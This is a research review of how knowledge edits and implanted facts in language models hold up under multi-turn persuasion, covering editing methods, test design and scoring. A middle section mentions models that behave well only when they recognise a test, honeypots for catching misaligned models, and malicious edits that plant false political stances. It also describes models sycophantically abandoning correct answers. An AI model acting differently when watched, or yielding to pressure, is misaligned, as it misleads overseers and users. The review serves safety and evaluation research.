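# Do facts edited into a language model's weights hold up under multi-turn persuasion?

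## Edited facts and the attempt to argue them away

A large language model answers factual questions from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers can later change some of these numbers so that the model answers a particular question differently, which is usually called knowledge editing or model editing. They usually do this to correct outdated or mistaken facts because retraining the model costs far more than altering a small part of it. The standard way to check an edit is to ask the model the edited question and read its answer. This doesn't test whether the model will keep the new answer if a user disputes it over several turns, as may happen in actual use.

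Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object, and an edit as (s, r, o → o'). Here o is the model's answer before the edit, and o' is the answer the editor wants it to give instead. The original answer is false or outdated if the edit corrects the model, but true if the edit plants a falsehood.

In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, so that it named the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, which Stephen King wrote. In this example, s is the novel, r is authorship, o is King and o' is Dawkins.

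Suppose a user who owns the book objects when the edited model names Dawkins as its author. The user is the persuader, a role that a second language model can also play, and can try several kinds of argument, or appeals. They can appeal to authority by saying that the publisher's catalogue lists King, or to logic by pointing out that Dawkins writes non-fiction about evolution, so a thriller about a captive novelist would be odd among his books. They can also simply repeat that King wrote it, or apply emotional pressure by saying that they feel insulted and will fail an exam over this. If the model goes back to King, that is a reversion. In the dialogue that Ma and colleagues print, the edited model ended up contradicting itself about the author, while the unedited model kept saying King wrote the book when a user doubted it.

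### Ways to install a new answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a *local edit* computes a small change to a few of them for one stated fact. The best-known local methods are based on the view that one component of each layer, the feed-forward network, works somewhat like a lookup table in which a subject's name retrieves the facts associated with it. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method ROME as a causal analysis that finds the layer holding the fact, followed by an update that rewrites weights in that layer. Its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit aim to insert many facts at once and to disturb the rest of the model's knowledge less. For the *Misery* edit, such a method receives little more than a sentence fragment ("The author of *Misery* is") and the name to put in place of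 King's, with no explanation of why a biologist wrote a thriller.

*Synthetic document finetuning* teaches the new answer through text, much as ordinary training taught the old one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which the new answer is true, including background and consequences. A language model then writes documents set in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, which are criticised and revised in a further pass. The researchers train the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, and a tag in front of the synthetic ones, the model too readily brings up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. A corpus for *Misery* might include a bookseller's catalogue, an interview about Dawkins's unexpected turn to fiction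 and a film review crediting him with the story. These would present his authorship as settled fact, without arguing for it, and would include details that the model could cite when a user objects.

An *in-context edit* states the new answer in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model answers "Stephen King" again once the prompt is removed. The simplest form is a system prompt, the text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. Slocum and colleagues had a Claude model write 20 such prompts, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that worked best. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) is more elaborate. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) describes an IKE prompt that contains the new fact and 32 demonstrations, which show the model how to apply the fact to reworded questions and leave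 unrelated facts alone.

A prompt also leaves the source of the fact in plain view, and models tend to mention it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that an unmodified Qwen3-8B, when it went along with a false fact in its prompt, almost always named the prompt as the source. (Their own method sits between the categories. They train a model on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag, so that the model will later accept whatever new fact stands in the tag.)

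A *pretraining fact* is one that the model learned in ordinary training and that nobody has edited. King's authorship is such a fact in almost any model. It presumably appeared many times in the training data, in reviews, film credits and lists of his novels, all of which agree. Even unedited models, however, give up some correct answers more readily than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost never gave up a correct answer over three turns of pressure when they could check the user's claim in one step, but did so much more often on puzzles where checking took many steps. A model should need only one step to check a claim about who wrote a famous novel.

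### Why a direct question is a weak test

Part of the problem is that an edit can be scored as successful even when the model barely favors the new answer. Youssef and colleagues explain that on CounterFact, a standard collection of counterfactual edits, the usual measure counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer, o', a higher probability than the original answer, o. An edited model that gives Dawkins a probability of 0.41 and King 0.40 would pass. If a user then writes that King wrote the book, King's name becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, and this may be enough to raise King's probability above Dawkins's.

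The problem persists under stricter scoring. Ma and colleagues required the new answer to appear in the text that the model generated, and ROME edits to Llama-2-7B-chat still passed 99.9% of the time on the direct question, but only 16.9% when the prompt raised doubts about the answer. For IKE, the rate fell from 99.7% to 1.3%. The larger 13B model did better after a ROME edit, passing 44.8% of the time under doubt, so the exact size of the drop may not hold for other models. The doubting prompts are also rather artificial, since each is a single block of text and one contains a scripted apology, as though the model had already conceded. Still, an edit method can score near-perfectly on the direct question and very low under disagreement, which is a good reason to measure both. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) does so, using the same two doubting prompts alongside the ordinary accuracy test.

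An edited model can contradict its edit even when nobody argues with it. Cao and colleagues used ROME to edit a Mistral model so that it would say Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, supports an absolute right to gun ownership. The edited model said so, then called the claim "a bit misleading" and described a bill to ban assault weapons that it credited to her. A test that checked only the first sentence would have counted the edit as a success. Slocum and colleagues found a related weakness in AlphaEdit, which often installed one aspect of a fact without a coherent set of related facts. A persuader can probe this weakness by asking about those related facts, such as what else Dawkins wrote in the genre.

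### When a new answer ought to hold

Whether resistance to persuasion is good depends on the purpose of the edit, and it is useful when the edit corrects an outdated fact. Ma and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model from before 2023, with facts that had changed between April 2021 and April 2023. After the ROME edits, the model gave the up-to-date answer every time it was asked directly, but only 46.3% of the time under the doubting prompts. A user who doubts such an update is wrong, perhaps because they remember how things stood two years earlier, and a model that abandons the correct answer will reinforce their mistake.

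When an edit plants a falsehood, the model should give it up under persuasion. Cao and colleagues worry about edits that change what a model reports of politicians' positions. Their benchmark covers 2,178 documented opinions of 261 public figures, and one of its questions states the opposite stance, describes it as well documented, and asks the edited model why it is suggesting otherwise. An attacker wants the edit to survive that question, but everybody else should want a voter who quotes the record to get the original answer back. How often this would happen is unsettled. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that the stability of edited answers over several turns varied with the model and the editing method.

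A model should change its answer when given good evidence and keep it when given bad evidence, but even unedited models don't do this reliably. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases after sustained misleading persuasion on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, yet was slow to accept valid corrections on safety questions. Editing may make this worse. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that a long run of edits can change how a model weighs an outside document against its own memory, even for facts that were not edited.

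Some safety research needs a model to keep believing a falsehood despite good evidence against it. Sutradhar and Roger describe four uses. Researchers build model organisms, which are models given a flaw or a false picture of their situation to study the result. They set up honeypots, which are situations that tempt a misaligned model into revealing its misalignment. They overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, so that someone trying to misuse the model gets wrong instructions. They would also like to convince a model under evaluation that it isn't being evaluated, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

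An implanted answer is of little use for these safety applications if the model abandons it when questioned. A misuser can persuade the model to give the real recipe, and a model that works out the truth about a honeypot will behave well. Slocum and colleagues say safety applications require models to treat implanted information as genuine knowledge. The same rate of reversion can therefore be good for a voter and bad for a researcher using a honeypot.

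Much of this literature speaks of what models "believe", a convenient word that can mislead. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that language models lack crisp beliefs and have something more like a collection of belief-like tendencies. Sutradhar and Roger use the word only to mean that a model behaves as if it believed the fact. If a model answers "Dawkins" when asked directly but abandons that answer in a debate, it is safer to report both behaviours than to call one of them the belief.

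### Edited, pretraining and in-context facts compared

One way to compare edited facts with pretraining facts is to test whether an edited model gives up the answer "Dawkins" sooner than an unedited model gives up the answer "King". This comparison is hard to make fairly because "King" is true and "Dawkins" is false, so only the edited model faces a persuader who is right. The edited model might give way because the edit was shallow or because it responds sensibly to the better argument, and a difference in rates alone cannot show which.

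Another difficulty is that many edits in the standard datasets replace facts the model could not reliably state beforehand, so it has little to revert to. Ma and colleagues found that unedited Llama-2-7B-chat produced the original answer for 31.8% of CounterFact items on the plain prompt, and 57.0% when they added instructions and examples.

Comparing a weight edit with an in-context edit of the same fact holds truth constant, because the persuader argues for King whether Dawkins's name is in the weights or in the prompt. But some kinds of weight edit hold up better than others. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, local edits and system prompts both failed under pressure, while answers implanted by synthetic documents mostly held unless they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that document-trained facts held up better under push-back than facts supplied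 in a prompt. Local edits and document training therefore need to be considered separately. No single study seems to have tested all four appeals against edited, in-context and pretraining facts, so the answer has to come from experiments that use different models, facts and methods of persuasion.

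## How a persuasion test is run and scored

To run a persuasion test, the tester edits a fact in the model's weights, then asks a question about it and keeps the fact in the test only if the model gives the new answer. A persuader then argues for the original answer over several turns. The tester repeats the question after each turn, and once more at the end in a fresh conversation. Researchers carry out these steps differently, which can change the result a good deal.

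The test should include only edits that the model reproduces when asked directly, because persuasion can't change an answer the model never gave. Ma and colleagues ran their dialogues on 50 edits that had passed this check, and they made one edit at a time so that edits couldn't interfere with each other. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies unedited models, likewise keeps only conversations that open with a correct answer. A tester should also ask the model the question before the edit, to check that it has an original answer to return to.

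The persuader can follow a script or argue live. A script gives every tested model the same messages. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* used GPT-4o-mini to write three appeals in advance for each question and technique. Each message first claimed that a particular answer was correct, then made the appeal. The repetition condition used only the claim, so comparing it with the other conditions shows what an appeal adds to a bare assertion.

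Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet argue live with the edited model for four turns, pointing out contradictions in what it said. This is closer to a real dispute than a fixed script is, but each tested model faces different arguments, and a talkative model presumably gives the persuader more to attack. Sutradhar and Roger used two fixed user messages, the first asking whether the model is sure and the second saying that authoritative sources contradict it. They scored only the end of the conversation, so if the model gave up the edited fact, either message could have caused it.

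Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user and told it to ask about related matters without suggesting either answer. A reversion in these dialogues shows that related questions can bring back the original answer, but it doesn't show whether persuasion can.

The quality of the messages also matters, especially when a test compares kinds of appeal, because a kind that is written worse than the others will look less persuasive than it is. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports that an annotator rated a sample of its machine-written messages at an average of 4.38 out of 5. The faults included emotional appeals that wandered off topic.

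The repeated question should stay out of the dialogue. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, the tester shows the model the conversation so far plus the original question, records the answer, and deletes that exchange before the next turn. Otherwise the model would reread its earlier answers at every turn and might repeat them for consistency. Huang and colleagues use a similar method with a yes/no question, and take the answer from the model's probabilities for the first word of its response. They keep this check separate from the model's reply in the dialogue because a model can reject an argument there and still change its answer when asked the question.

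A model's weights don't change during a conversation, and unless it has a memory feature, nothing carries over to the next one. A model that conceded that King wrote *Misery* should therefore answer "Dawkins" again in the fresh conversation at the end, however thoroughly the persuader won. This doesn't show that the concession was insincere, as it probably would if a person did the same the next morning. The fresh conversations show how often the model reverts without persuasion. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so if one answers "King" in 4 of 90 fresh conversations, about 4 of the reversions in the dialogues might have happened without a persuader.

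### Retention and the per-turn rate

*Retention* after a given turn is the share of the facts held at the start for which the model still gives the new answer. The *reversion rate* is the share for which it has gone back to the original answer. The two don't always add up to 100%, because the model sometimes ends up with neither answer. Ma and colleagues separately counted dialogues in which the model rejected the new answer without settling on either one.

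The *per-turn reversion rate* is the number of reversions at turn t divided by the number of facts still held just before turn t. In an invented example, an edit method has installed 90 facts, and over four turns the model reverts on 27, 9, 6 and 3 of them:

| Turn | Held before the turn | Reversions | Per-turn rate | Retention after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 27 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
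| 2 | 63 | 9 | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 54 | 6 | 11.1% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 48 | 3 | 6.3% | 50.0% |

Retention after four turns is 45 out of 90, or 50%. More than half of the losses came from the first message, which that figure alone does not show.

This arithmetic comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to follow patients over time. They call the per-turn rate a hazard, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* uses it for the risk that a model gives its first wrong answer at a given turn. Retention is the product of the shares that survive each turn, here 0.700 × 0.857 × 0.889 × 0.938 = 0.50. This product is called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to unsafe replies over ten turns. The estimate is useful when some dialogues stop early, because a dialogue that ends after two turns can still count towards the rates for those two turns.

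The per-turn reversion rate can fall even if the model isn't becoming more resistant to persuasion, because fragile facts tend to revert first. Suppose that 30 of the 90 facts are fragile, with an 80% chance of reverting at every turn, and that the other 60 have a 5% chance. On average, 24 fragile facts and 3 sturdy ones revert in the first turn, which is 30% of the total. In the second turn, about 8 of the remaining 63 revert, or 12%, although each fact's chance of reverting hasn't changed.

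Testers also have to decide how to score an edited fact that the model gives up and later recovers. Survival analysis counts the fact as lost from the first reversion, even if the model recovers it later. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* scores the answer at the turn in question, so a fact that the model gave up at turn 1 and recovered by turn 3 counts as held at turn 3. If the model recovered 5 of the 45 lost facts in the table by the last turn, retention would still be 50% under survival analysis but 56% under turn-by-turn scoring.

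### Why the starting point matters

Suppose two methods each attempt 100 edits (again with invented numbers). The first starts with 90 held facts and keeps 45 after four turns, while the second starts with 40 and keeps 24. More facts survive with the first method, but the second has higher retention, 60% compared with 50%. Retention measures how firmly an installed fact holds, but someone who wants as many corrected facts as possible to survive should prefer the first method.

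Even then, the second method's lead is doubtful. With so few facts, the standard error on the ten-point difference is about nine points, so the difference could easily be chance. The 40 facts that the second method installed may also be the easy ones. It would be fairer to compare the two methods only on facts that both installed.

Published scores use different denominators. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* reports a score of 27.32% for GPT-4o as a share of all questions, including those it got wrong before any persuasion. GPT-4o initially answered 55.85% of the questions correctly and gave up 51.08% of those correct answers, so its retention was about 49%.

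The main score used by Huang and colleagues can overstate robustness. They count the answers that went from right to wrong, divide by the total number of questions, and subtract the result from 100%. A model that got half the questions right and then changed all of those answers to wrong ones would still score 50%, because the total includes the questions it got wrong from the start.

### Deciding what the model answered

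The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for a name, but a search for "King" would count "it was not King" as a reversion. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding whatever follows words such as "not" or "instead of" before they look for the original answer. "Dawkins wrote it, not King" is then scored correctly, but "King did not write it" would presumably still count as a reversion, because the name comes before the "not".

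Multiple-choice and yes/no questions avoid the need to interpret free text, but they leave no room for "I'm no longer sure". If the options include both Dawkins and King, the question also supplies the original answer, so an open question is better for testing whether the model produces King unprompted.

A second language model can judge the whole reply. Slocum and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to decide whether each reply fitted the implanted fact or the true one, and they discarded ambiguous replies. This is reasonable if few replies are ambiguous, but it can overstate how well the edit held if the model has become evasive. Suppose that after a debate 40 replies out of 100 fit the implanted fact, 20 fit the true one and 40 are ambiguous. The implanted fact scores 67% if the ambiguous replies are dropped and 40% if they are kept. Testers should report how many replies they dropped.

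### Adoption and compliance

*Compliance* means saying what the persuader wants without accepting it as true. "Since you insist, let's say King" and "Stephen King wrote *Misery*" both contain the original answer, but only the second presents it as a fact. A string match scores both replies the same, but a judge model might distinguish them.

*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) first used a string match to find answers that agreed with the persuader, then had a judge model sort them. The judge was told to label an answer as persuasion if the tested model stated the claim flatly, and as compliance if it hedged with a phrase such as "in this hypothetical scenario" or "according to the provided text". A third label was for answers the string match had flagged by mistake.

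One of Cai's printed examples shows how hard it is to distinguish persuasion from compliance. The persuader told the tested model that "origin country" referred to the culture that shaped an artist's music, and that the Australian singer Delta Goodrem therefore came from India. The model answered "India" and explained that this was the correct label under the definition it had been given. The judge classified this as persuasion, though by the judge's own instructions it looks more like compliance. DeepSeek-Chat served as persuader, tested model and judge, so an independent human check of a sample of the verdicts would have helped.

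Sutradhar and Roger apply a similar rule to the new answer. Their judge fails a response that attributes the fact to the prompt, even if the model does so only in its written reasoning. They note that after they trained a model to stop citing the prompt, a judge that looked for citations became harder to trust, because the training had targeted what the judge measured. They therefore also counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's intermediate layers as it answered.

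Another approach compares what a model says in the discussion with what it answers in private. Social psychologists have long distinguished public compliance from private acceptance in people. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) applies this distinction to groups of language models, recording each model's public stance and private answer in every round. Earlier work on such groups had mostly found that models agreed in public but kept their own view in private. This study found the reverse, as most switches to a falsehood appeared in the private answers but were never voiced in the discussion. A tester who reads only the public replies could therefore count too many reversions or too few.

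A private question still doesn't prove that the model has adopted the persuader's answer, because the model reads the persuader's messages first and may go along with them there too. A task that depends on the fact but doesn't ask for it is a more convincing check. After the argument over who wrote *Misery*, for example, the tester could ask for other books by the same author. A model that answers "King" to the persuader and then recommends *The Selfish Gene* has agreed with the persuader but hasn't applied that answer to the new task. Slocum and colleagues use such indirect tasks to see how far an implanted fact spreads, and the same tasks would work at the end of a dialogue.

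### Whether the tested model remembers the argument

In an ordinary chat, the model sees the whole conversation. Cai objects that this can make a model seem harder to persuade than it is, because a model that rejects the first argument will tend to reject the second too, partly to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Cai calls this "refusal inertia". In Cai's test, the persuader therefore remembers every attempt and learns from it, while the tested model starts each attempt with no memory of the earlier ones.

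Because the model is reset between turns, eight turns are eight separate first attempts, and the persuader needs only one to succeed. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of the eight will succeed about 94% of the time. Cai's headline figure of 96% on 50 facts is thus compatible with a model that resists most individual messages. The study also doesn't measure refusal inertia, because it reset the tested model in all five versions of the attack. Measuring it would require a comparison group that received the same messages and kept the earlier ones in context.

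Memory of earlier turns can also help the persuader. Once a model has written "you're right, I apologise", that concession is part of the text it continues from, so staying consistent now favours the original answer. The scripted apology in one of Ma and colleagues' doubting prompts may have the same effect, so we can't tell from that prompt whether the model would have conceded by itself.

To test whether an edit survives an argument with a user, the model should have the earlier turns in its context, as it does in normal use. Removing the earlier turns before each new message is more useful for comparing the strength of single messages, such as an appeal to authority and an appeal to emotion. In both designs, the prompt that carries an in-context edit has to stay in place.

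### Separating the edit from the truth

The persuader argues for the truth when attacking the *Misery* edit, but against it when attacking an unedited model's answer of "King". True claims are usually easier to defend, and they fit with the other facts stored in the model's weights.

Even unedited models change their answers more readily when the persuader is right. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, nine models gave up an average of 93% of their wrong answers to hard exam questions when the persuader argued for the right answer, compared with 79% of their right answers when the persuader argued for a wrong one. Some of that gap may arise because models are probably less confident in their wrong answers. Still, a 14-point gap without any editing is large enough to distort a comparison between edited and unedited facts.

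The way around this is to vary the edit and the truth separately, which gives four cells:

| | Held answer is true | Held answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining fact** | The unedited model says King, and the persuader argues for Dawkins | The unedited model is mistaken, and the persuader argues for the correct answer |
| **Edited fact** | The edit updates an outdated answer, and the persuader argues for the outdated one | The edit plants Dawkins, and the persuader argues for King |

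Edited and unedited facts are then compared within a column, where the held answers are all true or all false. With invented numbers, retention might be 80% for true answers and 45% for false ones in the unedited row, and 60% and 25% in the edited row. Comparing the unedited "King" with the edited "Dawkins" gives a gap of 55 points (80% against 25%), but within each column retention is only 20 points lower for edited facts. The other 35 points come from the difference between defending a truth and defending a falsehood, and would be there without any edit. In-context edits can go in a third row.

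*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* covers both pretraining cells, because its persuaders correct wrong answers and attack right ones. Ma and colleagues print one example dialogue for each of three cells: the false *Misery* edit, the same question put to an unedited model, and an edit to an up-to-date answer, after which the model drifted back to the outdated one. One dialogue per cell is not enough to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

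The facts in the four cells will never be identical. A model's own mistakes tend to concern obscure or difficult matters, while planted falsehoods often concern things it would otherwise get right. Testers can match the facts by topic and by how well known they are, and three further controls help with the differences that remain.

*Initial confidence.* Huang and colleagues found that models yielded sooner on questions where they were initially less confident. The researchers had tried to remove doubtful questions by keeping only the 1,236 of 1,786 that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. But a small model may be unsure of answers that GPT-4o gives confidently, so the tester should measure each tested model's confidence before and after the edit. Calculating confidence from the probabilities of the candidate answers is better than asking the model for a score, because asking made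 the models easier to persuade on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

A local edit works by raising the probability of the new answer after one particular wording, so an edited model may assign Dawkins a high probability after that wording and a much lower one after others. Averaging the probability over several rewordings should give a fairer match between an edited fact and a pretraining fact.

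A longer conversation can weaken an edit even if nobody disagrees with it. When Ma and colleagues put a roughly 300-word passage about the subject, with the original answer removed, before the question, the success rate of ROME edits to Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 99.9% to 55.7%. A persuasion test should therefore include a control dialogue that has the same number of turns and stays on the same subject but contains no argument. Only losses beyond those in the control dialogue should be attributed to persuasion.

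In some dialogues the persuader should argue for a name that is neither the original nor the new answer, such as the horror novelist Peter Straub. If the model switches from Dawkins to Straub as readily as to King, it is probably just agreeable, or the edit is weak whatever the alternative. If it switches only to King, something left over from the original answer is probably helping the persuader. Facts dated after the end of a model's training data offer a similar check. For example, Slocum and colleagues implant the false fact that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, which nothing in the training data contradicted. A model that drops such a fact under pressure may have found it implausible, but it can't be returning to an answer it learned in training.

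The full design requires a lot of computing. Four appeals with two target answers each, plus one neutral dialogue, make nine conditions per cell, or 36 across the four cells. Adding in-context edits or a second editing method would increase that number. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* tested only unedited models, with seven kinds of message and three turns, and its dialogues took about 48 hours of computing per model.

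## How pretraining facts respond to each kind of argument

Unedited models also give up correct answers under persuasion, so a reversion rate for edited facts means little unless the same persuader is also tested on an unedited model. In published experiments, unedited models gave up between about one in six and nearly all of their correct answers, depending on the model and the questions. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

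### Losses turn by turn

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* compares nine models over three turns. If a model first answered an exam question correctly, the persuader argued for the wrong option that GPT-4o-mini chose as most plausible.

The first message had the largest effect. By the end of turn 3, GPT-4o had lost about half of its correct answers (the 27.32% score discussed earlier), and the other eight models had lost between 68% and 97%.

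Corrections worked even better. GPT-4o switched to the right answer on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 99%. A model that accepts everything would score perfectly on this measure, so GPT-4o's lower figure need not be a sign of stubbornness, though the paper treats it as one. The gap between the share of corrections a model accepted and the share of right answers it gave up is more informative. That gap was 34 points for GPT-4o, which gave up 51% of its right answers, but only 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave up 97%, so whether the persuader was right made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B.

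Newer versions of the open models were easier to mislead than their predecessors. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% of its correct answers, compared with 68% for Qwen2-7B, and Mistral-7B lost 83% in version 0.3, up from 73% in version 0.2. Llama's rise from 95% to 97% is too small to mean much. The researchers suspect the cause is training on human preferences, which can reward agreeable replies, but they didn't test this.

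These losses probably overstate what would happen to a fact as well known as King's authorship of *Misery*. On average, the nine models got only 39% of the exam questions right. At that accuracy, if a question has ten options and a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, about one in six of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, which are presumably easy to dislodge.

Subjects that the models knew better also tended to hold up better. Biology and psychology had the highest initial accuracy, at 61% and 54%, and the models gave up about 55% of their correct answers in each. Physics had the lowest, at 23%, and they gave up 75%. Engineering is an exception, with 35% initial accuracy and 84% of correct answers lost. (These averages seem to include models that the researchers had trained to resist persuasion, so the order of the subjects is more reliable than the exact levels.)

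Huang and colleagues give a finer breakdown by turn, using a design from an early experiment on persuading language models. In *The Earth Is Flat because...* (2023), Xu and colleagues argued against correct answers by repeating the false claim or by appealing to logic, a source's credibility, or emotion. They found that these conversations could lead models to assert falsehoods as obvious as the claim that the Earth is flat.

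When Huang and colleagues rebuilt this experiment, the persuader opened every dialogue with a bare statement of the form "I believe that..." and introduced the appeal only at turn 2. Turn 1 therefore shows the effect of contradiction without argument. The table gives the per-turn rate at which each model gave up correct answers, calculated from the study's counts. It pools the four appeals, so in some dialogues the later turns only repeat the claim.

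| Model | Turn 1 (claim only) | Turn 2 (first appeal) | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Still held after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 5.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.8% | 30.1% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 46.5% | 31.3% | 11.2% | 5.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 40.8% | 39.4% | 11.7% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 55.5% | 56.8% | 8.8% | 3.1% | 17.0% |
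| Llama 3.2-3B | 75.4% | 56.5% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 8.5% |

Five of the six models lost between a third and three quarters of their correct answers as soon as someone disagreed, before any argument was given. GPT-4o-mini lost only 7% at that point. It lost the most correct answers on the second turn, when the appeals began.

For Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B, the rate hardly changed between turns 1 and 2. The most fragile answers had already changed in turn 1, so an equally persuasive second message should have changed a smaller share of the rest. The second message was therefore probably more persuasive, either because it contained an argument or because the user was insisting. By turn 3 the rate had fallen to around 10% in every model. A one-turn test would miss much of the loss, but extending the dialogue beyond four turns would probably add little.

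These counts appear to come from runs where the model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 5. Asking for that rating made GPT-4o-mini easier to persuade, so it would probably keep more of its answers in an ordinary conversation.

A model's confidence can fall before its answer changes. On the questions where GPT-4o-mini abandoned the correct answer at turn 4, its average confidence score fell from 4.34 before the dialogue to 3.90 after turn 3, while it was still answering correctly. On the questions where it never abandoned the correct answer, the score stayed around 4.5. Low initial confidence doesn't reliably predict a change, however. In Qwen 2.5-7B, the answers that never changed had started with an average score of 2.85, compared with 4.01 for those that changed at turn 1. Llama 3.2-3B showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

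Retention also depends heavily on the subject. When the models were not asked for confidence scores, GPT-4o-mini kept 84% of its correct answers to general-knowledge questions but only 43% on medical research questions, and Llama 3.3-70B kept 45% and 13%. The formula in the paper's main text divides by all questions, but an appendix divides only by those the model answered correctly at the start. The appendix is almost certainly right, so the scores can serve as retention rates. Llama 3.2-3B scored 1.5% on the medical questions, and under the main formula it would have had to answer at least 98.5% of them correctly before the persuasion began, which is implausible for such a small model.

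### Two comparisons of the appeals

The first table, from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, shows the share of initially correct answers that the models abandoned after three turns of misleading persuasion. "Repetition" means restating the claim without adding an appeal.

| Appeal | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Seven small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition (claim only) | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| Authority: an institution | 40.2% | 76.0% |
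| Authority: an expert | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| Logic: reasoning | 40.3% | 73.4% |
| Logic: evidence | 40.9% | 74.0% |
| Positive emotion | 34.1% | 65.8% |
| Negative emotion | 34.7% | 65.9% |

These averages combine the exam questions with safety questions, where the harmless option is correct. GPT-4o gave up only 12% of its correct answers on the safety questions, so the first column would be higher for the exam questions alone.

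*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,919 facts from CounterFact. A model wrote one message arguing for a false answer, using one of eleven psychological strategies, and the same model then read the message and answered the question. The next table shows the share of questions on which it gave the false answer. It includes the strategies closest to the four appeals, and "fluency", which means making a claim easy to take in. The GPT-4o column is approximate because it averages the results for four categories of fact, weighted by category size.

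| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% | 19% |
| Authority | 32.9% | 42.1% | 61.5% | 20% |
| Logic (argument quality) | 31.5% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 17% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% | 23% |
| Emotion (affective forecasting) | 25.9% | 43.0% | 68.9% | 19% |
| Fluency | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% | 30% |

Each model faced messages it had generated itself, so the columns shouldn't be compared with one another. The scores also include facts the model didn't know beforehand. Unedited models often can't state the original answer to a CounterFact question, so some successful persuasion attempts probably met no resistance.

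### Authority

An authority appeal relies on who supports the claim. One question Huang and colleagues used was whether identical twins can be of different genders, and the answer in their key is no. According to their authority message, the "National Institute of Genetics", a leading body in genetic research, has documented such twins.

For the two GPT models in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, citing an institution raised the loss of correct answers by 8 points over the bare claim, and citing a named expert raised it by 6. Neither made any real difference for the small open models. The citations were not evidence for either answer. On one psychology question, the researchers' messages attributed the right answer to the American Psychological Association when the persuader was correcting the model, and the wrong answer when the persuader was misleading it. A model without a search engine can't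 look up the citation, but it could notice that the claim conflicts with other things it has learned about the subject.

Appeals to authority had mixed effects in the experiments by Ju and colleagues. Compared with messages with no specified strategy, they raised the success rate by 4 points for Llama and lowered it by 7 for Falcon. In all four models they worked relatively best on facts about people. In one example, a self-described scholar of European cultural history cited a Paris research institute and convinced GPT-4o that the German writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, when the correct answer was Munich. A long list of arguments for the same claim failed. The opposite happened on a question about the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists, where the list of arguments persuaded GPT-4o that it was Thai and the scholar did not. These are two hand-picked cases, but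 it makes some sense that a historian's word would count for more on where a writer worked than on a matter that common sense can settle.

Huang and colleagues also tested a note that gave the persuader a supervisory role over the model. With this note, Llama 3.3-70B kept 32% of its correct general-knowledge answers, down from 45%. GPT-4o-mini barely changed, and Mistral 7B's retention rose from 9% to 27%. Mistral's improvement may have had nothing to do with rank, because a note presenting the persuader as "one of us" raised its retention almost as much, to 26%. Any extra text after the question might have had this effect.

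### Logic

The logical message about the twins is that a rare mutation affecting the sex chromosomes early in development could make one twin male and the other female. This is a poor example of a false claim, because doctors have described a few pairs of identical twins in which one twin lost a Y chromosome and developed as a girl. A model that changes its answer after reading the message may have become more accurate.

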